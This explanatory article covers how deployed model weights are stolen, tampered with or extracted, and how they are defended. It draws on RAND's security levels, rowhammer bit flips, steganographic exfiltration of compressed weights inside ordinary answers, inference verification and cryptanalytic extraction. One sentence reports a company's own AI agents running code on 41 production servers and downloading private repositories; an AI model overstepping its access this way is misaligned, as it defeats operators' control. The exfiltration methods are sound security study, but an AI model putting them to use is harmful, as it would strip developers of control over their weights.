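# Theft, tampering and leakage of deployed model weights, and the random numbers used to protect them

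## What model weights are, where they are kept, and who attacks them

Model weights are the numbers in a machine-learning model that training adjusts and that stay fixed once the model is in use. Together with the architecture, which specifies the calculations and their order, they determine what the model outputs. Because weights are ordinary data, an attacker can steal the model by copying the file or change what it does by editing the file. Studying the weights closely can also reveal facts about the people whose records were used in training. Most defences come from cryptography and chip design, and many depend on a secret number that an attacker must not be able to guess.

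### One small layer, and seventy billion numbers

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Take a layer with three inputs and two outputs. Its weights form a matrix $W$ with two rows and three columns, and each output also has an offset, or bias, in the list $b$. The layer computes

$$y = \max(0,\; Wx + b), \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -1 & 2 \\ 1.5 & 0 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 \\ -0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

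For the input $x = (1, 2, 1)$, the first output is 0.5 − 2 + 2 + 0.1 = 0.6, and the second is 0.8. Changing the 2 in the top row to −2 lowers the first sum to −3.4. The maximum then sets the first output to 0, while the second stays at 0.8.

That layer has eight parameters, six weights and two biases, though "weights" usually means both. A layer with 8,192 inputs and as many outputs has about 67 million parameters, and a large language model has hundreds of matrices of roughly that size. Seventy billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes each, or 70 GB at one byte each. Precision can affect file size more than the number of parameters does. DeepSeek-R1 has more parameters than Llama-3.1-405B, but Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) note in *InstantInfer*, a study of how long models take to start, that Llama takes up more storage because its weights have 16 bits each and DeepSeek-R1's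 have 8.

The weights of the most capable models take up terabytes, according to the research organisation RAND (2024), which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice. The architecture contains far less information. An engineer can memorise it, and a thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

### From storage to the processor

A finished model is first saved as a checkpoint, a snapshot of the weights on disk or in a cloud storage service. Storage administrators and anyone who has stolen their credentials can read it, and anyone with permission to publish a new version can overwrite it. Disk encryption protects the weights from someone who steals the drive, but not from someone using an account that has the right to decrypt them. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) assumes an attacker who edits the checkpoint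 before the server loads it and who knows the architecture, every parameter and the code that runs the model.

The file travels from storage over a network, where a wiretap could copy it if the link is unencrypted. Operators also have an incentive to keep more copies, because this can make models load faster. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), eight instances of a model took about 2,560 seconds each to load at once from shared storage. A shared pool of memory that kept the model's blocks nearby cut this to about 320 seconds. The weights can also be read from that pool, and RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways that thieves get past a main defence.

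The server then reads the weights from disk into its main memory and copies them to the memory of the graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic. Yuan and colleagues measured a startup time of about 160 seconds for a model of roughly 70 billion parameters. Operators repeat this loading when demand surges, when a server crashes and when they update the model. While the weights are in main memory, the operating system can read and write them. The hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several customers, can do the same unless special hardware protection prevents it.

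The weights stay in GPU memory for as long as the service runs. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, point out that the programs that answer queries read the weights at every step and never modify them. Any change during service is therefore a fault or an attack. The weights are also unencrypted there, because the chip needs them too fast to decrypt them at each access. Confidential computing, a hardware mode that isolates a workload from the rest of the machine, encrypts the transfer into the GPU and blocks outside code from accessing its memory. On the Nvidia chips that Jain and colleagues describe, it does not encrypt the memory itself. They say that it increases delay by 10 to 20 per cent and that most services run without it. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, note more generally that encryption can protect weights in storage and on the network,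 but that the weights must be decrypted for the model to run.

Some models run inside phone apps rather than on a server. The file packed into the app holds the weights, the layout of the network and the format of its inputs. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on such apps, describes how an attacker can take an app apart, extract a model that recognises traffic signs, alter it and reassemble the app. The phone's owner can do this without anyone's permission, and there is no record of it in the developer's server logs because the attack doesn't involve those servers.

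### Integrity, privacy and intellectual property

Papers on protecting weights tend to list three stakes together, though each involves a different kind of loss. *EIM-TRNG* (Zhou, Almalky and colleagues, 2025), which proposes hiding weights with randomness from memory chips, opens with "integrity, privacy, and intellectual property".

Integrity means that the weights in use are exactly the ones the developer released, bit for bit. Privacy concerns the people in the training data, because the weights may retain traces of their names, faces or medical notes. Intellectual property is the developer's investment in the model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost and pays only to run the model, which RAND estimated cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

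Suppose a company trains a diagnostic model on a hospital's records, and a contractor copies the weights file. The company no longer has exclusive control of the model. The patients are also at risk, because the contractor can search the weights for traces of their records with no query limit or monitoring. But the hospital's own copy is unchanged and gives the same diagnoses as before, so neither comparing it with the original nor any other inspection of the weights can reveal that someone copied them.

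An attacker can also corrupt a few weights in memory without reading any of them, which breaks the model's integrity but gives the attacker no information. This matters when judging defences, because a paper may cite all three stakes but protect only some of them. Zhou and colleagues go on to describe an attacker who wants to extract the weights and can observe the memory that holds them. A defence against this attacker protects the investment, and protects patients to the extent that an attack on them requires having the weights, but it does not ensure that the weights are unaltered.

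Nobody can recall model weights once they have leaked. According to RAND, at least one leading model, and perhaps two, had leaked by 2024: a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

### Attackers, by the access they start with

Paying users have the least access. They can send queries and read the answers, which researchers call black-box access. An attacker with white-box access can read the weights and architecture, and so can calculate how each weight affects the output, where a user can only guess. Answers alone are still enough for distillation, which the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, issued a warning with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA about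 "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the six had drawn billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The advisory also said that the Chinese government was probably aware, as Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported. Even without a copy of the weights, the companies stood to gain part of the value of the investment behind the models.

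An attacker may be another tenant renting space on the same hardware. Cloud providers separate customers in software, but the customers may share memory chips, network switches and the links between GPUs. Jain and colleagues describe one hostile tenant who reaches GPU memory through the management network or a modified driver, and another who does so from a GPU on the same high-speed fabric. Both see raw bytes with no labels, but this does little to protect the weights because the serving software lays them out in long, regular blocks.

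Someone who holds the device can go further, and has time. *LoREnc* (2026) proposes a way to lock models that run on customers' hardware. It assumes that such a person can inspect the memory and analyse the stored weights, and relies on a protected area of the chip to keep them from getting the keys. A data centre technician who can attach a probe to the wires between processor and GPU is in much the same position.

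Insiders already have authorized access, and the 32 experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that they were a significant risk, though the experts disagreed about much else. The best-known prosecution shows both the danger and the difficulty of proving who was behind a theft. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. The judge later upheld the trade secret convictions but threw out the espionage convictions because, in his view, the evidence did not prove that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding received a sentence of one day less than a year in prison, Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google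 engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The secrets concerned Google's AI supercomputing and, so far as these accounts show, not model weights, but an employee with access to weights could try the same thing.

State services can combine all of these positions. They can open customer accounts, rent the server next door or bribe an employee. RAND listed 38 ways to get at weights and scored how feasible each was for five grades of attacker, from amateurs to the best-equipped states. It also used these grades to set security levels. Eight of the 38 looked out of reach for all but the top two grades. The scores for those two grades are the least certain, because experts disagreed most about them and states rarely publish their successes. Even a strong intruder faces practical limits. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes one who has broken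 into the server and can read the unencrypted weights, but cannot plug in a USB drive and so has to send the whole file out over the network.

### Keys, hashes and signatures

A key is a secret string of bits. A common length is 256, which allows $2^{256}$ possibilities, far too many to try. Encryption uses the key to turn a file into something that looks like noise to anyone without the key. In one simple form, an algorithm stretches the key into a long stream of bits and flips the file's bits wherever the stream has a 1. Flipping the same bits again restores the original file.

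With this form of encryption, an attacker who flips one bit of the encrypted file flips the same bit of the decrypted weight, even without knowing the weight's value before or after. Encryption alone therefore hides weights but may not protect them from tampering, so some encryption modes add a separate integrity check.

A hash function reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. Changing one bit of a 140 GB file changes about half the bits of its fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. But the fingerprint has to come from a trusted source, because an attacker who can replace both the model and the fingerprint published beside it can make them match.

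Digital signatures deal with this. The developer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Signing software computes a hash of the weights, then uses the hash and the private key to produce a short value, the signature. Anyone can verify the signature with the public key, but only the holder of the private key could have made it. A valid signature shows that the file came from the developer and has not been altered. It does not keep the weights secret, and a stolen copy also passes the check. A server usually verifies the signature when it loads the file, so the check misses later changes in memory. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* excludes those changes because they bypass anything done at loading.

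### Why hammering one row of memory disturbs the next

Such changes are possible because of how memory chips store data. Main memory and GPU memory are both dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM. Each cell consists of a capacitor, which holds a small electric charge, and a transistor that acts as its gate. A charged capacitor stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. The cells form a grid in which each row shares a control wire and each column shares a data wire.

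To read anything, the memory controller has to activate a whole row by raising the voltage on the row's control wire, which opens every gate in the row. The column wires start at half the supply voltage, so a full capacitor raises its wire's voltage slightly and an empty one lowers it. An amplifier at the end of each wire detects the change and drives the signal to a clear 1 or 0, which also rewrites the cell at full strength before the row closes.

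Capacitors leak, so a cell left alone would lose its value. The controller prevents this by refreshing every row, typically once every 64 milliseconds, with the same cycle of sensing and rewriting. A cell keeps its value as long as its charge stays on the correct side of the halfway mark until the next refresh.

Hammering, which means activating a row repeatedly, can make the refresh fail. Each activation swings the voltage on the row's control wire, and the neighbouring rows are so close that some of their cells lose a little charge. One activation does no harm, but opening and closing a row takes only about 50 nanoseconds, which leaves time for more than a million activations between two refreshes. If a neighbouring cell drifts past halfway in that time, the amplifier reads the wrong value and the refresh writes it back at full strength.

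The attacker only reads repeatedly from the hammered row and never accesses the one beside it, so the rules that stop one program from writing to another's memory do not apply. Zhou and colleagues found that some cells flip every time under the same hammering, while others flip unpredictably. They also note that Kim and colleagues, who first described the effect, found nearly 85 per cent of the DDR3 modules they tested to be vulnerable. The newer DDR5 generation has resisted the attack better, although researchers have since successfully attacked two DDR5 devices.

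A tenant whose data lies in the row next to a model's weights may therefore be able to change those weights without write access to them. How much one flipped bit matters depends on the number format. In the small layer above, flipping only the sign bit changed 2 to −2.

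## Copying weights out of a server

To steal a model from a data centre, a thief has to reach a machine that holds the weights and then move a very large file off it before anyone intervenes. RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, is mostly about the first step. Later papers and at least one developer's safety policy use its scale to describe how well a model is protected.

### Thirty-eight attack vectors

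RAND sorted its 38 ways of getting at weights, which it calls "attack vectors", into nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a known flaw that the operator has not patched |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access-control system | 4 | Planting a backdoor in the product that checks logins |
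| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a second, less secure copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers (distillation) |
| Reaching protected data or networks | 3 | Tapping a cable |
| Physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Going through a vendor that holds the developer's information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

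Many of these attack vectors are ordinary. One of RAND's examples, the breach of the password manager LastPass, started with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. RAND listed a vector if there was evidence of a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts knew of attacks that had never become public. RAND left out attacks that corrupt or disable a model, so the list covers only theft and imitation.

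Strong security in one category does not make up for weakness in another. For example, if a company patches every server within hours, someone could still copy its weights from a forgotten backup.

### Where the feasibility scores come from

RAND grades attackers from OC1 to OC5 by "operational capacity", which combines money, skills and existing access. Attackers at each grade can do everything that those at the grade below can. The feasibility scores run from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

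A score is a rough estimate of how likely a single operation by the most capable attacker in the grade is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic protection. Success means that the step brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain, so a 5 does not mean that theft is likely. If many groups try, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the score indicates.

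The scores are judgements, informed by 32 experts whom RAND interviewed. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six came from government and six from the security industry, two researched insider threats, and four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier organisations. They gave estimates, commented on drafts of the table and debated the scores in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on the scores they thought were wrong. RAND calls the outcome a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. It overruled experts only where known attacks contradicted them, for instance when someone called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out.

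If the scores are wrong, RAND thinks they may well be too low, because many state attacks stay secret. States also reuse their tools, so the next break-in costs much less than the first.

### Five security levels

Each security level (SL) describes the protection needed against the attacker grade with the same number. RAND placed each measure at the lowest level where the attack it counters scores above 1, then adjusted the levels with the experts. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

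| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Restricted and logged access, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, encryption keys in a management system, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
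| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer could meet every SL2 requirement and still have little protection against a disgruntled engineer.

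The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about basic matters at the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others found this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, partly because some of the equipment still had to be developed.

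### Where developers stand in 2026

The evidence here is mostly developers' own commitments and outsiders' estimates. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to protecting weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public commitment. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but said none of this was public.

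Commitments to protect weights can also be weaker than they sound. ailabwatch, a blog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, describes a Google DeepMind framework that recommends security levels from roughly SL2 to roughly SL4 as models become more capable. The top level applies once AI research happens largely without people. The blog objects that these are only recommendations and that DeepMind gives outsiders no way to hold it to them. It also reports that Anthropic says it has implemented a standard meant to protect weights against most attackers. The post is undated, and both policies may have changed since.

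*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended RAND's framework from weights to the know-how behind them, which can leak in a short conversation. In it, RAND notes that the measures at the lower levels are close to practices that most frontier developers "might already be implementing". This is also a guess, but it is consistent with the others, and together they suggest security between SL2 and SL3. They give no reason to think that any developer could keep out a state that made its weights a priority. Gekker and colleagues rank keeping out such a state among the hardest problems in AI security.

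### Known leaks and intrusions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023 and a Mistral model leaked in 2024. The leaks are consistent with that finding if a leak does not count as a theft, and the report lists "theft or leakage" as separate possibilities. The finding also can't cover thefts that nobody noticed or that a company kept quiet. The report mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, including a breach of Microsoft's email systems.

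At least two intrusions since then have come close to where weights are kept. In July 2026 an intruder reached internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face, which hosts model files for much of the field, but the company found no evidence of tampering with public models (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI later reported that its own AI agents had run code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories (Sabin, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, 2026). Neither account mentions weights being copied.

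In October criminals twice broke into Fireworks, a company that provides AI systems to more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that they took billing records, access credentials, datasets and "other AI-related data". The last category could include weights, but Greig does not say that it does.

### The arithmetic of a slow theft

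*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, by Brown, Rivera and colleagues, examines how much protection the size of the weights gives. In its scenario, the attacker can send data out only inside the model's ordinary answers, because the operator inspects outgoing traffic. The attacker opens many customer accounts and hides a few bits of the weights in each answer those accounts receive. Hiding data in innocent-looking text or pictures is called steganography.

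The time this takes, in days, and the chance of finishing undetected are

$$T = \frac{M}{c \times E \times N \times s}, \qquad P = (1-p)^{T}$$

Here $M$ is the size of the model in bits and $c$ is the compression factor, so $c = 32$ means a file 32 times smaller. $E$ is the traffic each account receives per day, $N$ is the number of accounts, and $s$ is the fraction of the traffic that can carry hidden data. The operator has a fixed chance $p$ of detecting the attack each day. Brown and colleagues also define $c$ as a reduction in size, but their printed formula multiplies $M$ by $c$, and their appendix sets $c$ to 1/32, which gives the same answer as dividing by 32.

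Their appendix describes a model about the size of GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, or 28.8 trillion bits. Each account receives ten pages of text a day, about 240,000 bits. The attacker runs 200,000 accounts, which is 0.2 per cent of an assumed 100 million daily users, and can use a tenth of the traffic. This lets out

$$240{,}000 \times 200{,}000 \times 0.1 = 4.8 \text{ billion bits a day}$$

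Without compression, the theft takes 28.8 trillion ÷ 4.8 billion = 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. If the chance of detection is 0.1 per cent each day, the attacker's chance of finishing undetected is $0.999^{6000}$, or about 0.25 per cent. Compressing the weights 32-fold cuts the time to 187.5 days and raises the chance of success to 83 per cent.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the operator had a 1 per cent chance per day of noticing, the compressed theft would succeed only 15 per cent of the time. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their formula keeps $p$ the same however active the attacker is, though 200,000 coordinated accounts may well be easier to spot than 200. They also leave out the computation needed to compress the weights on the victim's own server, which might attract attention.

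The kind of traffic affects the length of the theft even more than compression does. If every account also receives one picture a day, traffic grows 51-fold, and stealing the weights takes 118 days uncompressed or less than four days compressed. Even with a 1 per cent chance of detection each day, an attacker who compresses the weights then has a 96 per cent chance of success.

### Compressing a model in order to steal it

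Operators compress models to make them cheaper to run, usually to a half or a quarter of their original size. They can't go much further, because the compressed model has to answer queries quickly and well. A thief can compress the model more than this, even if it becomes useless, as long as further training can repair it.

Brown and colleagues' method cuts the weights into short groups and finds a small set of typical groups, called a codebook. It then replaces each real group with the number of the closest typical one. For example, a group of eight 16-bit weights takes up 128 bits. If the codebook has 256 entries, an entry's number takes up only eight bits, so each weight now needs one bit, plus a small share of the space for the codebook. The method then does the same to the remaining errors, up to four times, and each round adds some bits and some accuracy. After rebuilding the approximate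 weights, Brown and colleagues trained the model on ordinary text and example conversations to restore what it had lost.

They tried this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with about 1.5 billion weights, and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets about 25 per cent. The original model scored 56.5. After being compressed to 1.15 bits per weight and trained further on a billion tokens, it scored 54.9. When compressed to the same size with AQLM, a standard method for making models cheaper to run, it scored 23.5, no better than guessing. The further training used about 0.01 per cent as much text as Qwen2's original training. The same training applied to random weights gave a score of only 25.6, so it could not have taught the model its knowledge from scratch.

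The results for a larger model, Qwen2-7B, are less striking. At about 1.5 bits per weight it scored 48.5, compared with 34.0 for AQLM and 70.5 for the uncompressed model. At around three bits the two methods were level. Brown and colleagues gave Qwen2-7B only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller model received, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a thief who stole this copy would have a much worse model than the owner's.

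The headline compression figures are higher than these tests support. Going from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 is about a 14-fold reduction, which Brown and colleagues round up to 16-fold. In the worked case above, a 14-fold reduction would shorten the theft to about 431 days, with a 65 per cent chance of success. The 32-fold reduction in their appendix means half a bit per weight. The nearest setting they tested on the small model, 0.58 bits, lowered its MMLU score by about eight points.

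The figures of 100-fold and above are extrapolations, mainly from Llama-3-70B. Its weights still looked numerically close to the originals when compressed to a tenth of a bit each, a 160-fold reduction. But Brown and colleagues did not have the resources to fully evaluate the compressed Llama models, and small numerical errors in the weights can add up to poor answers. The measurements suggest that larger models compress better, so operators of very large models have reason to take compression of 100-fold or more seriously.

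### Limiting what leaves the server

The simplest defence that follows from the formula is an upload limit, which caps outgoing data close to the amount customers need. Brown and colleagues credit the proposal to Ryan Greenblatt, who also suggested compressing the model's answers so that the cap could be lower.

A cap does little if the attacker can use all the traffic it allows. In the GPT-4-sized example, 100 million users together receive 24 trillion bits of text a day, and the uncompressed model is 28.8 trillion bits. If the cap were set at legitimate demand and the attacker could use all of that traffic, the entire model would be out in a little over a day. Combining a cap with inspection stretches the theft to years by forcing the attacker to use a small share of the accounts and a small part of each answer.

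Pictures, voice and video need far more bandwidth than text. Brown and colleagues suggest generating them on separate machines, so that the server holding the language model's weights needs only a low-bandwidth connection for text. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about bandwidth limits. Some called them extremely useful and little burden to legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to the service. The answer probably depends partly on the product, because a text service can work under a cap that would make live video unusable.

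Changing the weights themselves has achieved less. Brown and colleagues trained a model so that its weights were 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. In the worked case, that adds less than three weeks to a six-month theft.

Brown and colleagues also looked at a scheme that keeps altering the weights without altering the model's answers. In the part of a language model called attention, some results depend only on the product of two matrices. The operator can multiply one of them by a third matrix and cancel the effect in the other, which changes the stored numbers but not the product. This is meant to stop pieces stolen on different days from fitting together, but an attacker can use standard linear algebra to bring them back into a common form. Brown and colleagues recovered a usable single layer this way, though relearning the whole model at once was much harder. They concluded that the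 scheme is insufficient on its own. They favour a forensic watermark, a hidden mark that shows which server a stolen copy came from, but it helps only after the theft.

### Checking the answers

An operator can also test whether the model would have given each outgoing answer. A careful attacker can hide data in sentences that read normally, so looking for strange text is not enough. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) presents a test based on how language models choose their words.

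At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server then draws one at random. This randomness lets an attacker hide data in the output. Where "large" and "big" are both plausible, for example, the attacker can pick one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1. The randomness normally comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that turns a starting value, the seed, into a series of numbers that look random. Anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the series. If the operator fixes the seed, rerunning the same model on the same prompt should produce the same tokens, and any token the attacker substituted would not match.

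A separate, trusted server therefore repeats the calculation and checks the answer token by token. This takes less computation than generating the answer, because the checker already has the full text and can process all the tokens in parallel. The match isn't perfect, because tiny differences in arithmetic between the two runs sometimes change which token is chosen when the choice is close. The checker has to tolerate these mismatches, so the attacker can still hide a little data among them.

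Rinberg and colleagues cut the information an attacker could send out by more than 99.5 per cent on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. They give the false-alarm rate as $10^{-2}$ in one place and $10^{-2}$ per cent in another, a hundredfold difference in the number of false alarms staff would have to investigate.

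Delaying a thief by months can be almost as useful as preventing the theft if the model is out of date by the time the thief has all of it. Compression shortens the delay. If the file stores 16 bits per weight and the thief can shrink it 14-fold, a 200-day transfer takes about two weeks. That may still be long enough for an incident team to notice, but not for the model to lose its value. The checking server also needs its own copy of the weights, so the operator has one more machine to protect.

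Checking answers catches only those that the model would not have given, so it does not detect a customer who collects genuine answers to train an imitation.

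## Recovering weights from a model's answers

A model's answers depend on its weights, so each answer carries some information about them. With a simple model, a customer can work out every weight by collecting enough answers. Encrypting the weight file does not prevent this, because the customer doesn't need access to it. Researchers have used the same general idea to recover the last layer of several commercial language models, but not a whole model.

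### Three unknowns, three queries

Logistic regression, one of the simplest models in commercial use, multiplies each input by a weight, adds an offset and converts the total into a probability. With two inputs, it computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \beta)}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \beta$$

A thief who sees $p$ can compute the left-hand side of the second form, so each answer gives a linear equation in the three unknowns $w_1$, $w_2$ and $\beta$. Suppose a service returns 0.6225 for the input (0, 0), 0.9241 for (1, 0) and 0.3775 for (0, 1). The left-hand sides are 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5. The first equation gives $\beta = 0.5$, and subtracting that from the other two gives $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -1$.

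An attacker can recover the $d + 1$ unknowns of a model with $d$ inputs by making $d + 1$ suitable queries, however much data the owner used to train it. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) needed 41 queries on average for the two-class models they tested, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices at the time. On Amazon's service, they copied a model that recognised handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds. They had trained the Amazon model in their own account as a stand-in for a victim's.

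Rounding the probabilities makes the result less exact. Rounding to two decimal places in the example above gives a $w_1$ of about 1.95, and an attacker can improve on that with more queries. A service can also return only the predicted class. Tramèr and colleagues still made copies that matched their targets on more than 99 per cent of possible inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

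They also attacked a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters. Its equations are not linear, so they searched for weights that fitted the answers. After 11,125 queries the copy agreed with the original on 99.96 per cent of test cases. A search like this doesn't necessarily recover the original weights, because different weights can give nearly the same answers.

### Finding the point where a neuron switches on

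Many networks use ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function in the small layer shown earlier, which replaces negative sums with 0. Each output of such a layer comes from one neuron, which is off while its sum is negative and on while it is positive. As long as no neuron switches, the whole network is a linear function of its inputs. When a neuron switches, the slope of the output changes abruptly, by an amount that depends on that neuron's weights.

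Take a neuron that computes $\max(0,\; 2x_1 - x_2 - 1)$, and suppose the output layer multiplies the result by 3. At the input (1, 1) the sum inside the maximum is zero, which makes this a critical point of the neuron. The attacker measures the slopes on both sides of it by changing one input at a time by a tiny amount. Where the neuron is off, other neurons might make the output rise by 1 per unit of $x_1$ and by 4 per unit of $x_2$. Where it is on, the slopes would then be 7 and 1. Subtracting the first pair of slopes from the second removes the other neurons' contribution and leaves 6 and −3, so the two weights are in the ratio 2 to −1.

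The attacker can't tell whether the weights are 2 and −1 with an output multiplier of 3, or 4 and −2 with a multiplier of 1.5, but this doesn't matter because both versions give the same answer to every query. The attacker can calculate the offset from the critical point, where the weighted inputs and the offset must sum to zero. To find critical points, the attacker moves along a straight line through the space of inputs, looks for two places where the slope differs, and narrows the interval between them.

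The sign is harder to recover. A difference of 6 and −3 also fits a neuron with weights −2 and 1 that is on where the first neuron is off. Unlike the scale, the sign affects the model's answers, so the attacker has to find out where the neuron is on.

Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its outputs for any input and use them as the inputs to the second layer. Researchers call this peeling off a layer. Deeper layers are harder to recover because the attacker no longer controls their inputs directly. If a neuron in the previous layer is off, it outputs zero, and the weights connecting it to the next layer don't affect the slope. The attacker can therefore recover only some of a neuron's weights at each critical point and has to combine the results from several points.

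### From one hidden layer to eight

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated the weights like the secret key of a cipher, which an analyst tries to recover by choosing inputs and studying the outputs. They counted a copy $g$ of a model $f$ as successful if, over a chosen set of inputs,

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x) - g(x)| \le \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

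for very small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. In under an hour and with about three million queries, they extracted a digit-recognition network of about 100,000 parameters. The copy's answers differed from the original's by at most $2^{-25}$, or about three parts in a hundred million.

That network had one hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the output), and nearly all its parameters were weights on the 784 inputs from each image. The deepest network they extracted had three hidden layers and 1,110 parameters. To find the signs in deeper layers, they had to try every combination, so each extra neuron doubled the work.

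Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, removed the doubling. Starting at a critical point, they changed the input in a direction that strongly affected the chosen neuron, then in the opposite direction. The neuron passes the change along only when it is on, so the larger change in the output usually marks the on side. Combining about 200 such tests per neuron made the result reliable. The running time now grew polynomially, as a power of the number of neurons. They recovered the signs of an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, about 1.2 million parameters, in roughly half an hour on a 256-core computer.

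But this experiment recovered only the signs. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out that it assumed the rest of each weight was already known, and that the existing method for finding the rest broke down after about three layers. One reason was that the method wrongly assigned neurons from deeper layers to the layer being recovered. They corrected this and other faults and carried out the first complete polynomial-time attack, on networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, the larger of which had about 25,000 parameters. The copies were very accurate on only 73 per cent of the input space.

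All these attacks need numerical outputs. If the service returns only a label such as "cat" or "dog", an attacker can still search for inputs where the label changes. These inputs form a boundary between the two classes, made of flat pieces that meet at bends where a neuron switches. The bends give the attacker information that would otherwise come from the slopes. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) attacked networks of up to 100,000 parameters using only labels, which took several hours on one processor core. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reports that finding the signs still took exponential time.

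Ito and colleagues found a way to recover the signs without further queries, using data the attacker has already collected for the other steps. They extracted trained networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons, or roughly 14,000 parameters, from labels alone. The copies matched the originals' labels on more than 98 per cent of 100,000 inputs. The inputs were random numbers, not pictures, so the figure does not directly measure how well a copy would classify real images.

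The largest networks that researchers have fully recovered in these experiments therefore have about 100,000 parameters, while the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier is 700,000 times larger. Size is not the only obstacle, because the attacks also generally assume that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any numbers as input and receives precise outputs, though the label-only versions don't need precise outputs. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, a 2026 paper on image networks, addresses the need to know the architecture. Language models pose a more basic difficulty because their inputs are words, which an attacker can't change by tiny amounts.

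### A defence that lasted a year

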